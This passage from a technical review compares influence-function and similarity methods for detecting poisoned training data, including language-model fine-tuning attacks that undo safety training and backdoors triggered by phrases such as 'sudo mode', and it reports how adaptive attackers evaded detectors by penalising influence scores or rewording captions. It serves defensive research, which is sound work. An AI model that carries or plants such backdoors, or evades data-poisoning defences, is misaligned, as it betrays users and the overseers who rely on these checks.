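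A variant, GAS-L, divides each layer's gradient by its length. In one test, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the gradient's length. Ordinary GAS could therefore miss an attack that acted mainly through the layers between them.

### Finding the target

Hammoudeh and Lowd built a framework called FIT on the idea that a few poisons should stand out among the influences on their target:

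1. Compute the GAS score of every training example for each test input that might be a target.
2. For each test input, subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread.
3. Take the *κ*-th largest result as that input's score, and rank the test inputs by it.
4. Choose a likely target from the top of the ranking and remove the training examples with unusually high influence on it.
5. Retrain the model, and repeat the removal if the suspicious prediction has not changed.

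A few extreme values hardly change the median or the chosen measure of spread, but they would pull the mean towards the poisoned examples and increase the standard deviation, partly hiding those examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and *κ* is 10. For a normal input whose influences follow a bell curve, the tenth largest influence is about 3.1 standard deviations above the middle. If 50 poisons each have an influence on a target input that is 8 standard deviations above the middle, the tenth largest is at least 8, and the target rises to the top of the ranking. An attack with fewer than *κ* poisons is much harder to detect.

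Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on four attacks:

- A speech backdoor used a short burst of noise to make a network mistake each spoken digit for the next one up. The training data had 3,000 clean recordings, and 30 poisoned ones for each digit.
- An image backdoor used either one or four altered pixels or faint noise across the picture, with 150 poisons in a training set of 10,000.
- A text attack on a language model that judges film reviews added 50 poisons to 67,349 clean examples, aiming to change the prediction for a chosen phrase.
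- A clean-label image attack, the convex polytope method, placed 50 poisons in a training set of 25,000.

FIT ranked the targets almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack. For the clean-label attack, its AUPRC was above 0.8. Because that attack has a single target, the score is the average of 1 divided by the target's rank. Hammoudeh and Lowd read 0.8 as an average rank of 1.25, but that is too generous, because three first places and one fifth place would also score 0.8, with an average rank of 2. Still, the target was usually at or near the top.

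The baselines for FIT were rankings based on the model's confidence and on distance. One distance ranking put the inputs farthest from their *κ*-th nearest training example first, and another put the closest first. Only the farthest-first ranking performed nearly as well as FIT, and only on the image backdoor. A target can evidently lie in a sparse region under one attack and a dense one under another, so distance alone doesn't reliably identify targets.

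### Removing the poisons

The next table shows the results when Hammoudeh and Lowd used GAS and one known target, chosen at random, to decide which training examples to remove. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Attack success before | Test accuracy before | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4 | 0.07 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
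| Image backdoor | 87.6 | 0.50 | 90.5 | 96.2 | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 99.6 | 0.02 | 97.9 | 94.2 | +0.2 |
| Clean-label images | 65.1 | 0.02 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 0.0 |

The procedure removes examples until the prediction for the chosen target changes, so attack success on that target was always zero afterwards. The small number of clean examples removed is better evidence that the procedure works, as is its effect on targets it had not used. Across all targets, attack success fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor, or to 6.7% with GAS-L.

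Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that, against the same clean-label attack, Deep k-NN discarded about 200 times as large a share of the clean images as GAS did. But GAS had been given a target, which Deep k-NN doesn't need. A fair comparison would account for FIT's mistakes in choosing a target.

Those mistakes are hard to estimate from the experiments because Hammoudeh and Lowd considered only successful attacks. FIT ranks test inputs against one another, so some input will be at the top even if nobody has poisoned the data. If a user chose an ordinary misclassified image by mistake, the procedure would keep deleting clean examples until the prediction changed. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting the number of deletions and having a person investigate once the limit is reached. An attacker might also add examples designed to trigger excessive deletion.

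FIT is also slow because it has to compare every test input with every training example at every checkpoint. For the large text model, Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked the inputs using very few checkpoints, then ran the full calculation only on the highest-ranked ones.

### Attackers who know about GAS

An attacker who knows how FIT works needs poisons that change the prediction without looking unusually influential. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested such an attack by adding a term to the convex polytope attack that penalises a high GAS score. The exact score depends on a training run that hasn't happened yet, so the attacker estimated it on substitute models.

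The attack lowered the AUPRC only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poisons and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the target. Removal still corrected the target's prediction and discarded at most 0.18% of clean examples for any pair of classes. For one pair, however, GAS removed only 17.5% of the poisons.

In a simpler test, the attacker built an image backdoor from pictures that already seemed to have little influence on the target. GAS still found the poisoned images with an AUPRC of 0.93, down 7%, even though the attacker knew the network's random starting parameters.

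These tests are better designed than the one for NNIF, because the attacker in the first of them optimised an estimate of the defence's score. They are still far from conclusive. Computing GAS took so much memory that the attacker could use only 40 poisons and four substitute checkpoints, which made the attack less successful even without any attempt to evade detection. The same researchers also designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and defences against adversarial examples have often passed their designers' tests and then failed against other researchers' attacks.

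FIT can also fail without such effort from the attacker if poisons make up a large share of the data, perhaps 10%, because they are then too common to count as outliers.

### Changing the test input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, start from a test input that is known to be affected, such as a stop sign that the model has misread. They measure how each training example's influence changes when they alter that input:

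1. Compute the influence of every training example on the affected input, using EK-FAC and the predicted label.
2. Give the input a random different label and blur, rotate or recolour the picture.
3. Compute the influences again and subtract the original values.
4. Repeat with several different alterations.
5. Flag the training examples whose helpful influence falls sharply under nearly all of them.

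A poisoned example helps the model make the attacker's prediction, so its influence should drop sharply when the label and the picture no longer fit the attack. Li and colleagues describe this drop as a negative change, but their printed formula gives helpful examples negative scores, which would make the change positive. Anyone implementing the method therefore needs to check the sign.

Changing only the label flags too many clean examples, because those with the attacker's chosen label also support the original prediction and oppose the new one. On a CIFAR-10 backdoor triggered by a small patch, label changes alone found 97.5% of the poisons, but only 4.0% of the flagged images were poisons. Altering the image as well found 99.1% of the poisons, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisons. The influence of clean examples probably changes less consistently across alterations, so requiring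 it to fall under nearly all of them removes many false alarms.

The next table compares Delta-Influence with a simple threshold on the EK-FAC scores. The faint-pattern attack spreads its trigger over the whole picture and, like the patch attack, changes labels. Gradient matching is a clean-label attack with a single target.

| Dataset and attack | Poisons found, EK-FAC | Precision, EK-FAC | Poisons found, Delta-Influence | Precision, Delta-Influence |
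|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Delta-Influence is more precise in every row, but most of the images it flags are clean. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, catching 99.1% of the patch attack's poisons meant discarding about 2,300 clean images. Retraining without the images Delta-Influence flagged brought the attack's success below 5% in all six cases, compared with three each for EK-FAC and activation clustering. Li and colleagues did not include GAS in the comparison, so it isn't clear which of the two corrections to ordinary influence works better.

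In the gradient-matching experiments on CIFAR-10, the method found fewer than a fifth of the poisons, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack completely. Removing only the poisons it missed left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. This could also explain the earlier result in which Deep k-NN found only 65 of 500 poisons but still stopped most attacks.

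The experiment leaves room for doubt because the two removals differed in size. At 3.3% precision, the flagged set contained roughly 2,800 clean images as well as 97 poisons, while the other set contained about 400 poisons and no clean images. Losing so many clean images might itself disrupt an attack on a single target. Removing only the 97 poisons would show whether that is enough to disrupt the attack.

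Knowing more of the targeted inputs improves detection. On a set of larger photographs with a patch backdoor, precision rose from 49.0% with one known target to 67.2% with ten. Starting from a known poison instead was unreliable. This worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found 8.4% of the gradient-matching poisons and the attack still succeeded every time. Similarity can make better use of confirmed poisons, as Han and colleagues showed with SAGE, which needed only two. Influence therefore seems better suited to a defender who knows which inputs were targeted, and similarity to one who has already found some of the poisons.

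*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to models that guess which website someone is visiting through the Tor anonymity network. With 3,000 poisoned training examples and 300 known affected inputs, the method raised accuracy on the poisoned examples to 87%, compared with 8% for the best of three ordinary models. Those models had no defence against poisoning, and the paper reports no detection rates, so the result doesn't show how well the influence step worked. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) adapts the idea to language models by reversing the sentiment of the text.

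### Too much influence or too much distance?

FIT and NNIF both examine the training examples behind a prediction, but they look for different faults. FIT looks for too much influence from a few examples, wherever they are. NNIF looks for influence from examples that are too far away, however evenly it is spread. Their definitions suggest how each would respond to four kinds of test input:

| Test input | Strongest influences | Where those examples lie | FIT | NNIF |
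|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Spread over many examples | Near | Passes | Passes |
| Adversarial, just past a boundary | Spread over many examples | Far | Probably passes | Flags |
| Target of a feature collision attack | Concentrated in the poisons | Near | Flags | Probably passes |
| Target of a gradient-matching attack | Concentrated in the poisons | Possibly far | Flags | May flag |

The last row is the most interesting for a detector that combines influence and distance, because gradient-matching poisons can lie far from their target and might also strongly influence the model's prediction for it.

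These are still predictions. Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF only on altered test inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd used poisoned data to compare influence and neighbour distance as ways to rank possible targets, but did not combine them.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) comes closer to a combination, using influence to narrow the search and a filter based on meaning to decide which examples are poisoned. To defend models that summarise text, it averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and passes the 20% with the largest averages, positive or negative, to the filter. The method is suited to detecting attacks that bias summaries in general, but it would probably miss a poison aimed at one input, because a strong effect on one document would barely change the average.

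A direct test could mostly use existing methods. FIT already lists the most influential training examples for each suspected target, and a nearest-neighbour search could give the rank and distance of each one. It is not yet known whether those distances would separate real targets from ordinary inputs that depend on a few unusual training examples.

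## In language and multimodal models, does influence or similarity find bad training data better?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. People usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small set of example requests and responses. An attacker who slips harmful examples into that set can undo the model's safety training. The most direct comparison of influence and similarity in this setting favours similarity by a wide margin, though part of the gap may come from how the test defines a correct answer.

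### A direct comparison on two language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained only small adapters, which are extra weights added to the attention layers. They then took harmful test requests and ranked the fine-tuning examples for each one by four methods:

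- the plain dot product of gradients, with no Hessian
- LiSSA, run for ten steps
- DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian by averaging the inverses for individual training examples
- RepSim, which compares embeddings from the final layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word)

In the main test, 20 of the fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, and the rest were harmless. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example is harmful. Coverage is the share of the 20 harmful examples that appear in the top 20. On both measures, a random ranking would score about the same as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the best score of any influence method, in per cent.

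| Model and share of harmful data | Accuracy, influence | Accuracy, similarity | Coverage, influence | Coverage, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, 50% | 95.0 | 97.5 | 65.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama2-7b, 25% | 52.5 | 97.5 | 33.8 | 49.7 |
| Llama2-7b, 8% | 7.3 | 97.7 | 14.3 | 51.3 |
| Mistral-7b, 50% | 92.5 | 100 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7b, 25% | 35.0 | 98.3 | 28.2 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7b, 8% | 21.2 | 96.0 | 10.8 | 16.1 |

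When 8% of the training data was harmful, the plain dot product was only 0.1% accurate on Llama2, far below the 8% expected by chance. Harmless examples almost always ranked first, perhaps because a few had such large gradients that they ranked highly for every request. For a request about insider trading, DataInf's top example was about recycling paper, while RepSim's was about stealing someone's identity.

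Similarity also found a smaller share of the harmful data when that data was rare. On Mistral, its top 20 matches included only about three of the 20 harmful examples. Checking the top match would nearly always reveal that the data contained harmful examples, but deleting the top 20 matches would leave most of those examples in place.

Li and colleagues also built backdoors by adding phrases such as "sudo mode" to the end of harmful requests. The models learnt to comply when the phrase was present and refuse when it was not. A training example counted as correct if it had the same trigger as the test request. On Llama2, the best influence method was 73% accurate with one trigger and 42.6% accurate with five, while similarity was 100% accurate in both cases. On Mistral with five triggers, the best influence method was 20.0% accurate and similarity was 95.7% accurate. The five-trigger data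 had six equally common kinds of example, so chance was about 17%.

The gap varied by task. On Llama2, the best influence method scored 99% at matching arithmetic problems of the same type, and similarity scored 100%. At matching sentences that express the same emotion, the best influence method scored 33.2% and similarity scored 88.5%.

### Does the test favour similarity?

The comparison counts a method as right when it picks training examples of the same kind as the test request. Retraining supports this standard for the harmful examples as a group. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data, so the harmful examples caused the behaviour.

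But an influence function estimates the effect of one example at a time. As with the stickered stop signs, deleting one of 20 similar examples may change very little, and a low influence score would then be accurate.

Similarity also benefits from how the data was built. The test requests and the harmful training requests both came from AdvBench, so they share topics and wording. For example, the requests about insider trading and identity theft both begin by asking for step-by-step instructions. RepSim could match them even if the model had learnt nothing from the training example. It performed well throughout fine-tuning, which is consistent with matching by content.

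The backdoor test has a similar problem. It uses five triggers and counts a training example as wrong if it pairs the same harmful request with a different trigger, even though that example may well have made the harmful response more likely. The triggers also come at the end of the request, probably close to the token whose embedding RepSim uses.

Li and colleagues checked whether the selected examples were useful for training by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest. For emotions and a set of sentence transformations, the models trained on RepSim's selection did best. For arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full data. So similar examples are good for teaching a task. The check did not cover harmful or backdoored data, and training on a selection is different from removing it to see whether a behaviour disappears.

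Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stricter test for language models trained from scratch. They trained one model on all the training sentences and another without any that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They looked for test items that only the first model got right, which shows that the removed sentences mattered. Then they checked whether influence ranked those sentences highly. On average, the highly ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property.

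Training examples that lack the property can still affect a model's accuracy. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Sindlinger and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, on 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. A test that accepts only examples of the same kind would have counted all of those influential sentences as errors.

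Influence can also pick up the wrong aspect of a response. As Sindlinger and colleagues summarise it, *Concept Influence* (2026) found that influence on the ordinary loss tends to surface examples related to generic concepts in the query instead of the trait being studied, and that measuring influence on the trait itself worked better. That tendency may help explain the example about recycling paper. The loss on a harmful answer depends on every word in it, so training on a harmless numbered list can help the model produce a harmful one.

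However, the way these tests define a correct answer can't explain all of influence's poor results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually reweighting or removing data. Simple text matching is also hard to beat on some tasks. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies in which BM25, a keyword search, was better than influence methods at finding training texts that support a fact. In one, it also beat an embedding-based search.

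*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

### Three explanations for the weak influence scores

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions did badly: errors in the inverse-Hessian calculation, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

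**Errors in the inverse Hessian.** Fine-tuned language models probably have a low-rank Hessian, so the loss curves in relatively few directions. Li and colleagues argue that damping then makes the inverse almost equal to *I*/*λ*, a multiple of the identity matrix, so influence becomes a dot product of gradients. They estimate the remaining difference as the size of the Hessian divided by *λ*².

That estimate holds only if the curvature is much smaller than the damping. In a direction with curvature *h*, the damped inverse is 1/(*h* + *λ*), which differs from 1/*λ* by *h*/(*λ*(*h* + *λ*)). With *λ* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.001, the difference is 0.099, close to the estimate of 0.1. With *h* = 1, the difference is 9.1, but the estimate is 100. Low rank alone therefore doesn't make the inverse uninformative, because the directions that do have curvature may be the ones that matter for the training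 examples.

The measured scores still fit the explanation, since LiSSA and the plain dot product had identical accuracy on Mistral at all three shares of harmful data. But as with NNIF, ten steps of LiSSA may be too few to move its approximation of the inverse Hessian far from the identity matrix. The experiment is therefore better evidence against comparing raw gradients than against an accurate influence function, and it did not include EK-FAC.

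The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. When Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of influence at successive points during fine-tuning, it was poor and unstable, and DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with that of the plain dot product. The parameters also kept changing after performance had levelled off, so it was unclear when to compute influence.

The low-loss penalty, which GAS corrects, may be part of the problem. The models trained for up to 50 passes over very small datasets and could have fitted many examples so closely that those examples had tiny gradients.

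Li and colleagues compared versions of Llama2 and found that the distance between their parameters did not track how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Versions compared | Distance between parameters | Difference in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Original and harmful fine-tuning | 0.13 | 90.71 |
| Harmful and mixed fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.47 |

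The distance the parameters move is almost no guide to how the model's behaviour changes, and Li and colleagues regard this mismatch as the most fundamental reason for the failure. But influence functions also take account of the direction of the parameter change, because they multiply it by the test gradient. If the test gradient is (1, 0), a change of (0.13, 0) raises the test loss by about 0.13, while a change of the same length, (0, 0.13), has no effect on it to a first approximation.

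A stronger version of the objection is that the test loss measures behaviour imperfectly. It measures only how likely the model is to produce one particular response, and a model could become less likely to produce that response but still comply using different words.

### Comparing gradients by direction

A follow-up by the same group gives some evidence that gradient length is part of the problem. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 250 harmful or backdoored examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 and tested six existing influence or gradient methods. One was LESS, which adapts TracIn to language models and compares only the directions of gradients.

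They also introduced RepT, which represents each example by joining two vectors. The first is the embedding of the last token of the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at the first token of the response, which shows how that embedding would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT ranks training examples by the cosine between their joined vector and that of the test input.

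The table shows the percentage of planted examples among the highest-ranked ones for Llama2-7b. Chance is 5%.

| Method | Harmful, top 10 | Harmful, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.1 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| TracIn | 3.5 | 13.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| LESS | 90.4 | 24.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| RepT | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.8 |

On harmful data, LESS put 26 times as many planted examples in the top ten as TracIn. LESS also differs from TracIn in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient length. The top 250 from LESS still included fewer than a quarter of the harmful examples, and LESS did little better than chance on the backdoor. Influence-based methods can do better on language models, since GAS removed almost all the poisons from the training data of a model that judges film reviews.

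RepT's results were almost perfect on all three models tested. They do not show that joining the embedding and the gradient helps, because the comparison did not include RepSim or any other method based on embeddings alone. The published formula also doesn't rescale the two vectors before joining them. If the embedding has much larger values than the gradient, which is likely, the score will be close to plain embedding similarity.

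### Allowing for chance in training

Influence scores can also change when someone trains the same model again, because the order of the examples and the starting parameters vary. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, treat influence as a statistical test of whether an example's effect stands out from this variation. Their method works as follows:

1. At many points during training, take a random batch of examples, add the suspect example, and measure how well the batch's gradients match the test input's gradient.
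2. Do the same with a batch that leaves the suspect example out.
3. Subtract matching measurements from a second training run, to reduce the trend that all the measurements share.
4. See how easily a threshold separates the measurements with the suspect example from those without it.

If a threshold gives a false positive rate *α* and misses a share *β* of the cases it should catch, the influence is

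*μ* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) − Φ⁻¹(*β*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With *α* = 5% and *β* = 20%, *μ* is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. The two sets of measurements are as distinct as two bell curves whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart.

To test this on poisoned data, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 example requests and responses, after adding 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The poisoning raised negative responses by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. Averaged over three training runs, f-INE placed more than 60% of the poisoned Biden examples in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between runs than those of LESS.

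One poisoned example asked for a story about Biden's childhood, and the response was only subtly negative. LESS scored it 0.04 because its average gradient similarity was ordinary. But at a few points in training, the measurements with and without the example differed sharply. f-INE scored it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%.

The improvement over LESS is useful, but a person reviewing the top 20% of the ranking would still have to check a little over 200 examples to find about 30 poisoned ones. The comparison also has no similarity baseline. Because the poisoned requests are about a named subject, even a search for "Biden" might find most of them.

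### Shortlisting by influence and filtering by meaning

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, the defence for summarisation models, uses DataInf to choose its shortlist, the 20% of fine-tuning examples with the most average influence. It flags a shortlisted example if it fails any of four checks:

- The summary is positive and the document negative, or the reverse.
- The summary contains toxic content.
- The summary contradicts facts in the document.
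- The summary describes one demographic group much more negatively than another.

These checks compare a summary with its document or look for known kinds of harm. They don't measure distance to other training examples.

The tests covered nine models and six datasets, with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The shortlist contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. A shortlist containing 80% of them would be 40% poisoned, compared with 10% for the whole dataset. After the checks, 86% to 96% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

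The reported recall of 84% to 94% probably counts only the poisons that reached the checks. For every model and attack, it is higher than the share of all poisons that made the shortlist, which would be impossible if recall counted every poison and the checks covered only the shortlist. If recall does leave out the poisons that missed the shortlist, the defence found about 80% of all poisons in its best cases (86% × 93%) and about 60% in its worst (71% × 84%).

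An attacker can weaken the first stage by choosing poisons with different amounts of influence. When a third of the poisons had high influence, a third medium and a third low, the reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and the share of flagged examples that were poisoned fell from 89.2% to 84.6%.

It is also unclear how much the influence stage contributes to detection, because the comparisons don't include running the four checks on the whole dataset. Doing so would probably raise more false alarms, but it could also find poisons that the shortlist leaves out. The checks need far less computation than influence, so shortlisting is only worthwhile if it improves detection. The checks also depend on knowing what kinds of harm to look for.

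### Similarity as a substitute for influence

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from a theory of influence but detect poisons by similarity in models that learn from images and text together. At any linear layer, as at the classifier's last layer discussed earlier, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their inputs to the layer times the agreement between the gradients at its output. Poisons that teach the same false association should push the layer's output in the same direction, making the second factor positive. Their combined influence then depends on how many there are and how similar their inputs are. A defender can look for repetition and similarity in the data without training the model or computing any gradients.

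TraceGuard takes its embeddings from CLIP, a public model that places images and texts in one space so that matching pairs lie close together. It computes six features for each image and its caption:

- **Neighbour support, from image to text:** how similar the caption is to the captions of the ten nearest images.
- **Neighbour support, from text to image:** how similar the image is to the images of the ten nearest captions.
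- **Neighbour disagreement:** how much the result differs between moving to image neighbours and then text neighbours, and moving in the opposite order.
- **Support gap:** how much closer the example is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
- **Phrase frequency:** how common the caption's most repeated phrase is in the dataset.
- **Erasure gain:** how much better the caption fits those of neighbouring images after one phrase is deleted.

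TraceGuard combines these features into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. The level of agreement between the rankings determines how many examples it removes. It then adjusts the selection by looking for uncommon phrases that the suspicious examples share.

Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The next-best filter, which checks whether each image matches its text, removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples. None of the other filters used influence, so the test does not directly compare influence and similarity.

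Removing most of the poisons did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all the poisons cut the success rate to 1.55%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the examples from datasets that contained no poison, and 20% from a mixture of several clean sources. An attacker who knew the method could sometimes evade it by rewording captions. When the attacker used two alternative phrasings in Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image search, the share of poisons TraceGuard found fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack remained effective.

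Li, Xiao and colleagues also checked how closely their features follow influence. For three attacks, they sampled up to 512 clean and 512 poisoned examples and used gradients to estimate how much each one strengthened the association the attacker wanted. They computed rank correlations between these estimates and the features.

| Attack | Rank correlations with influence | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after filtering |
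|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | up to 0.76 | 67.2% | 0.06% |
| BadCLIP++ | up to 0.67 | 88.7% | 4.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | −0.05 to 0.26 | 34.4% | 1.6% |

A feature did not have to track influence closely to find poisons, and tracking it closely was not enough. In Text-Guided Backdoor, no feature had a correlation with influence above 0.26, but in a separate test in the paper, phrase frequency alone caught every poison at a false positive rate of 5%. In BadCLIP, the two neighbour-support features had the highest correlations with influence, but each caught at most 4% of the poisons in that same test, no better than chance.

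The BadCLIP result also suggests that the influence estimates did not fully separate the poisons from the clean examples. If influence had ranked every poison above every clean example in an evenly split sample, a feature with the same distribution in both groups could have had a rank correlation of at most 0.5 with influence, well below 0.76. Some clean examples probably strengthened the attacker's association as much as the poisons did, for instance because their captions mentioned the same target.

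## When do influence estimates become unreliable?

Influence estimates gave poor results on language models, and the low-loss penalty can hide poisons that a model has fitted closely. Influence estimates can also fail a more basic test on ordinary image classifiers, which is to predict how test loss changes when researchers delete one training example and retrain the model. Their accuracy depends on how the model was trained, how large it is and which test input the researchers choose.

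### Weight decay and network size

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran this test on networks of increasing size. They began with a network small enough to compute its Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. When they widened the network from 8 units to 50, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

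For larger networks, the influence estimates were compared with the results of retraining for the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network and dataset | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with the median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.51 | 0.29 |
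| ResNet-50, MNIST | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation over eight test images was 0.11. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15 for both test images.

Each figure in the table comes from one test image and 40 retraining runs, so chance alone could move it by about 0.15. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It was also much lower for training images with middling influence than for the most influential ones.

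Weight decay did not always help. For the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

### Curvature, damping and non-convexity

The influence formula assumes that the curvature of the average loss stays the same as the parameters move, but a real loss can be almost flat at the trained parameters and steep a short distance away. Suppose that along one direction the slope of the loss at distance *θ* from the trained parameters is 0.01*θ* + *θ*³, and that deleting a training example lowers the slope by 0.01 everywhere. The curvature at the starting point is 0.01, so the formula predicts a move of 0.01/0.01 = 1. The new minimum is actually at *θ* = 0.2, where the original slope is 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01, so the estimate is five times too large.

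Damping of 0.04 would correct this, since 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) is 0.2. But no single amount of damping suits every direction. In another direction, where the curvature is 0.05 everywhere, the undamped formula correctly gives 0.2, and the same damping reduces it to 0.11.

Weight decay works differently because it adds curvature to the loss itself. If it raised the curvature in the first direction from 0.01 to 1, the estimate and the true answer would both be about 0.01. The estimate becomes accurate because the model has changed. In a deeper Iris network, Basu and colleagues increased weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075, which raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72, and the curvature fell substantially.

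They also found that the largest curvature grew with depth while the estimates got worse, and they attribute part of the decline to this growth. But high curvature alone should not be a problem, because the formula works well if the curvature stays constant. The estimates become unreliable when the curvature changes over the distance the parameters move.

Influence estimates can also be unreliable because a neural network's loss is non-convex and has many minima. Retraining can reach a different minimum from the original model's, but the influence formula describes the loss only near the current parameters.

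Training may also have stopped before reaching any minimum. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained their model for two more passes without deleting anything, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Deleting one image out of 1.2 million would probably have a far smaller effect, so the loss changes they measured after retraining may have come mostly from the extra training.

### Is retraining a fair test?

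Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random starting points. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and they point out that the earlier paper reported no statistical tests. Unlike in the original experiment, they retrained only the top layer and chose the training examples with the highest loss instead of the most influential ones.

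The measurements used to check influence estimates have also been questioned. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and in one comparison it was about 0.85 both for estimates that followed the true changes closely and for estimates that deviated widely from them. A second problem is that researchers usually save time by starting the retraining from the trained parameters. On MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply during such retraining, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum.

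Larger datasets make the test even harder. Deleting one example changes its weight by 1/150 on Iris but by only 1/60,000 on MNIST, so the true effect can be too small to distinguish from noise.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because of flaws in the test, there is no good evidence that influence estimates are inaccurate. This does not show that the estimates are accurate, and the correlations they measured also fell sharply on larger networks.

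### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the current parameters.
2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
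3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
5. Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

The first three arise because the quantity being estimated differs from the quantity wanted, and only the last two are errors in the estimate itself. The first three accounted for most of the gap across tasks that included image classification and language modelling.

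The question that remains is roughly this: how would the parameters change if the model had to do worse on one training example while keeping its other outputs, and its parameters, close to what they are now? More precisely, let *θ*ˢ be the trained parameters and *N* the number of training examples. Deleting example *z* means finding the *θ* that minimises

(1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*ˢ) − *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2)|*θ* − *θ*ˢ|², with *ε* = 1/*N*

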